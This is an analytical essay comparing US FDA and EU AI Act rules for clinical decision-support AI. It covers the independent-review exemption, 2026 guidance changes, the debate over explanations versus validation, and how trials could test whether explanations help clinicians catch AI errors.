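In the United States, a company can sell some clinical software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. European law has no equivalent exemption. Developers of high-risk medical AI will have to make it understandable to its users and also meet the ordinary rules for medical devices. The American approach therefore relies more on clinicians to catch errors, and the experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

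### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, gives the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

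- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis of those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

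Software that advises patients directly can't qualify, so an app that tells people whether a mole looks dangerous is a device.

One of FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure. It takes the patient's diagnosis and test results from the medical record, names the guidelines it applies, describes how the patient meets their criteria, and points out any missing information. A clinician can check that match against the record and the guidelines. This is similar to Fok and Weld's maze example, where a person can check a proposed route by tracing it. But a treatment can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for an unusual patient.

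The condition on independent review concerns what the software is for, so developers don't have to show that clinicians who review the basis of its advice reject wrong advice more often.

### Why image software falls outside

The condition on images excludes most of the systems in the experiments, including chest X-ray classifiers, polyp detectors and melanoma tools. FDA counts even an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

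Better explanations, such as similar cases or a written rationale, would not exempt either of two products that FDA gives as examples of devices. One calculates how irregular a skin lesion is, maps its structure, and classifies it as malignant or benign. The other gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses for an abnormality on a scan.

How FDA regulates software depends on the kind of data the software receives, even when the output is the same. FDA does not enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's written findings from a scan into a summary and a suggested diagnosis, but software that reads the scan itself is a device. Similarly, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device.

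FDA notes that image software has been classed as a device for many years, and Congress kept that classification. There is also a practical argument for treating image software differently. A clinician can compare a potassium level with the laboratory report and look up what a guideline recommends at that level. When software labels an X-ray "pneumonia" directly, the clinician has no intermediate fact to check, and heat maps have been a poor substitute.

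In American law, clinicians' review partly replaces FDA's review. FDA oversees software that analyses images and can require clearance or approval before sale. It does not check the accuracy of exempt software before sale, on the assumption that clinicians will use their own judgement. If they do not, the advice may have had no independent check.

### What FDA asks developers to show

FDA recommends that developers of exempt software give clinicians:

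- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for;
- the information it needs, how to obtain it, and why it is relevant;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, with a warning about missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

These are recommendations, and a developer can satisfy the law in other ways. Most of the list describes the system as a whole. Study results and a description of the training data help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but like any aggregate accuracy figure, they cannot show a clinician whether the advice about one patient is right. Only the patient-specific information can distinguish one piece of advice from another. FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic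 to the patient.

FDA also gives examples of software that fails the independent-review condition. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Clinicians know its purpose and have time to study its advice, but they can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression without providing the full reports of the studies it uses or identifying which studies best match the patient.

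Software for urgent decisions also fails this test, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. An alert for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device, even if it works only from the patient's record. FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to be worse in emergencies. But people also over-rely on suggestions without time pressure. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial had no patients waiting and still followed scores whose heat maps highlighted bones.

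### What changed in 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. FDA's website still listed the new guidance as final in September 2026.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Device | Not exempt, but FDA does not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
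| A risk score for a particular disease | Device | FDA does not enforce the device rules in some cases |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Device, because it is too directive | Device, because clinicians lack time to review its basis |
| Description of the algorithm | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

For example, FDA now chooses not to oversee software that predicts future cardiovascular disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. Such software remains subject to oversight if it predicts an event within 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA can reverse this choice at any time because it still considers such software a device.

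Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not defined when only one option is "clinically appropriate". This matters for checking as well as compliance, because software that wrongly rules out the alternatives will also produce a single recommendation, and a clinician would have to know about the alternatives to notice the error.

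However, the old preference for lists was not clearly safer, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study accepted a wrong first diagnosis far more often when it was at the top of a ranked list than when it was shown alone.

Gonzalez and Newberger call the 2022 disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet" and welcome the lighter ones. They also ask whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly validated risk scores can harm patients. Covington does not think FDA has fundamentally moved towards deregulation, because most of the old policies remain. It also says the guidance does not address AI. FDA mentions AI once, as an example of a general method that developers might summarise, but does not explain how a neural network could satisfy the independent-review condition.

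Congress may change which AI health products FDA oversees. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft from Senator Bill Cassidy that would assign some products to FDA and others to the federal office for health information technology. Cassidy invited comments until December 1. The draft's prospects are uncertain because he is leaving the chairmanship of the Senate health committee and his party is about to lose its majority (Holland & Knight, 2026).

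### The European rules

The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it.

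A developer could arguably satisfy both articles with good instructions and a well-calibrated confidence score. The European Commission's expert group on AI took a similar view before the Act. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), the group considered explanations useful but not necessary, as long as systems without them were transparent in other ways.

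Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes software that classifies emergency calls or prioritises emergency patients, but most diagnostic devices are high-risk because of separate product-safety laws, so a patient whose X-ray an AI misread would probably have no claim under Article 86.

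The EU's data protection law offers patients little more. It gives them rights over decisions made solely by automated means, but Ankolekar observes that most medical AI isn't covered because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight is supposed to protect patients, but it can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation, even if the clinician simply followed the AI.

Lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems in 2026:

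| Articles 13 and 14 | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final text left out a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, so they remain subject to both the high-risk duties and the medical device laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in a later chapter, so it may not have been postponed. But the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, so it is unclear what anyone could claim before December 2027.

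### Whether validation is enough

Philosophers, physicians and engineers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations. Alex London (2019) argues that medicine often has to manage without them. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work, because studies show that patients benefit. On this view, clinicians may likewise rely on a diagnostic system they can't explain if it performs well in rigorous tests.

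One reply is that a tablet is the same in every hospital, but an AI system's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff record data. The system may also be less accurate for some groups of patients that nobody has tested separately. Defenders of validation can answer that these are reasons to test the system in each hospital and keep monitoring it. An explanation doesn't measure the system's accuracy on new patients.

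Local testing takes a lot of patients, though. If a system's true sensitivity is 90%, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the disease to estimate it to within about 5 percentage points. If 5% of the patients scanned have the disease, the hospital needs 2,800 scans, or about 14,000 for separate estimates in five equally large groups. A small hospital could use the system for years before it had enough scans, and its clinicians would need some other protection in the meantime.

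Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend validation on philosophical grounds, arguing that people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable process even if they can't follow its steps. But a system can be reliable overall and unreliable for a subgroup, such as patients scanned at the bedside with a portable machine. An explanation might reveal that a case is unusual, but so might a warning about portable scanners. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a trustworthy result does not settle what a physician should do with it.

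Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object on more practical grounds that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. The later experiments with heat maps mostly support this objection. It is weaker against software that matches a patient's record to a guideline, because the clinician can check the match directly. Amann and colleagues add that vendors can design explanations that look trustworthy but leave out important parts of the model's reasoning. An exemption that depends on explanations could give vendors a reason to do this.

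Jia, Habli and colleagues approach the question from safety engineering, which requires developers to argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because validation data can't cover every patient or every later change in the population, Jia and colleagues use explanations as additional evidence. For example, a developer might use explanations to discover that a model for weaning patients off ventilators gives weight to something clinically irrelevant, and correct the model before release. They conclude that explanations are valuable for this purpose but can't establish safety by themselves.

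This is a good argument for requiring developers to use explanations to examine their models, and perhaps to show regulators the results. It is a weaker argument for the American exemption, because a safety engineer can look for patterns across thousands of explanations, while a clinician sees one explanation for one patient and has to decide whether to act on the advice.

FDA's recent thinking about generative AI puts more emphasis on validation. On August 18, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject, which requests comments and has no legal force. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to evaluate such devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. Developers would first test a device's medical knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirm its performance on real or realistic cases. According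 to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

### An accurate system that dispatchers ignored

Validating a system doesn't guarantee that people will act on its advice. Amann and colleagues examine software in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests without it. In a retrospective study, the software detected a larger share and did so sooner, sometimes by minutes, which matters because a patient is unlikely to survive after 15 minutes without chest compressions. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't, because they rarely acted adequately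 on the alerts.

Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may not have trusted the software, which produced many false alarms and gave neither a reason nor a confidence level. False alarms are hard to avoid when fewer than 1% of calls are about a cardiac arrest.

Dispatchers could already check an alert quickly by asking the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, as the protocol instructed. They would learn much more about the patient from the answer than from a list of the words that triggered the alert. They may have needed a reason to ask, and an explanation might have persuaded them to take more alerts seriously.

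Amann and colleagues conclude that the value of explanations depends on the system, its users and its role, and that each system needs its own assessment. Their conclusion makes sense for the Copenhagen software, and it is a reason not to make explanations a general legal requirement. A regulator could instead ask developers how users are supposed to check the advice, and accept a good follow-up question or a confirmatory test as a way to do so.

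### The clinician who has to answer for the decision

Another argument for explanations is that clinicians are responsible for their decisions and should therefore have grounds for them. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and shows a heat map. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she can't say.

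Supporters of validation can reply that doctors act on laboratory results every day without knowing how the analyser works, because the laboratory has a record of accuracy. But doctors combine a potassium level with other facts, while an AI diagnosis may replace their own reasoning. A doctor who can say only that the software is usually right can't discuss with a patient what else a nodule might be. An explanation could help with that discussion even if it never exposed an error, though a misleading one would make the discussion worse.

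It is less clear that clinicians should be blamed for missing an error that an explanation supposedly revealed. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial lost accuracy when shown biased scores, and heat maps that exposed the bias restored less than half of that loss. If conscientious clinicians usually miss such a warning, blaming one of them will probably do little to protect the next patient. It may even let a developer cite the explanation as proof that the clinician was warned.

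Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for faults that appear only across many patients, since no clinician sees enough cases to find them, but less so when the advice rests on another patient's blood test and the clinician could have caught the error by checking the name on the result.

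### Seeing a basis and finding an error

Whether FDA's independent-review condition protects patients depends on what has gone wrong. The information it recommends makes some errors easy to find and leaves others almost invisible:

| What went wrong | What the clinician sees | How the clinician could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| The software used an incorrect or outdated test result | The inputs | Compare them with the record |
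| It applied a guideline meant for other patients | The guideline and how the patient matched it | Read the guideline's criteria |
| The patient differs from those in the training data | A description of the data | Judge whether the difference matters |
| The model gave the right facts the wrong weight | The most influential variables | Know the right weight already |

In the last case, the software might correctly report that it recommended an extra scan because of breast density and family history. The clinician can confirm that both facts are in the record and relevant, and still not know whether together they justify the scan. The software in FDA's mammogram example could supply all the information it omits, satisfy the independent-review condition, and still leave clinicians in this position.

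The law therefore treats two different kinds of software alike. When software applies a published guideline, clinicians can review the basis of its advice and see whether the advice follows from the guideline and the record. When it uses a statistical model, clinicians get a list of influential variables, and such lists have rarely helped people using AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. With a language model, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, and a clinician can't tell by reading them whether they are.

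A narrower exemption would cover only software whose advice clinicians can derive from the patient's record and a cited source. Developers of other software would have to show that clinicians given the explanation catch more of the software's errors than clinicians given the advice alone. FDA already says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. But such a test can show that clinicians understand an explanation without showing whether they would reject wrong advice.

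Testing for that would be feasible. Suppose clinicians reject 50% of wrong advice without the explanation and the developer hopes to raise this to 60%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If the software is wrong a tenth of the time, each group has to make about 3,900 decisions in total. If the researchers select cases so that a third of the advice is wrong, the total falls to about 1,170 per group, or 39 clinicians judging 30 cases each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. The wrong advice should also come from the software's own mistakes, since errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot. The developer would also have to report how often clinicians rejected correct advice, because otherwise an explanation that made them distrust everything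 would pass.
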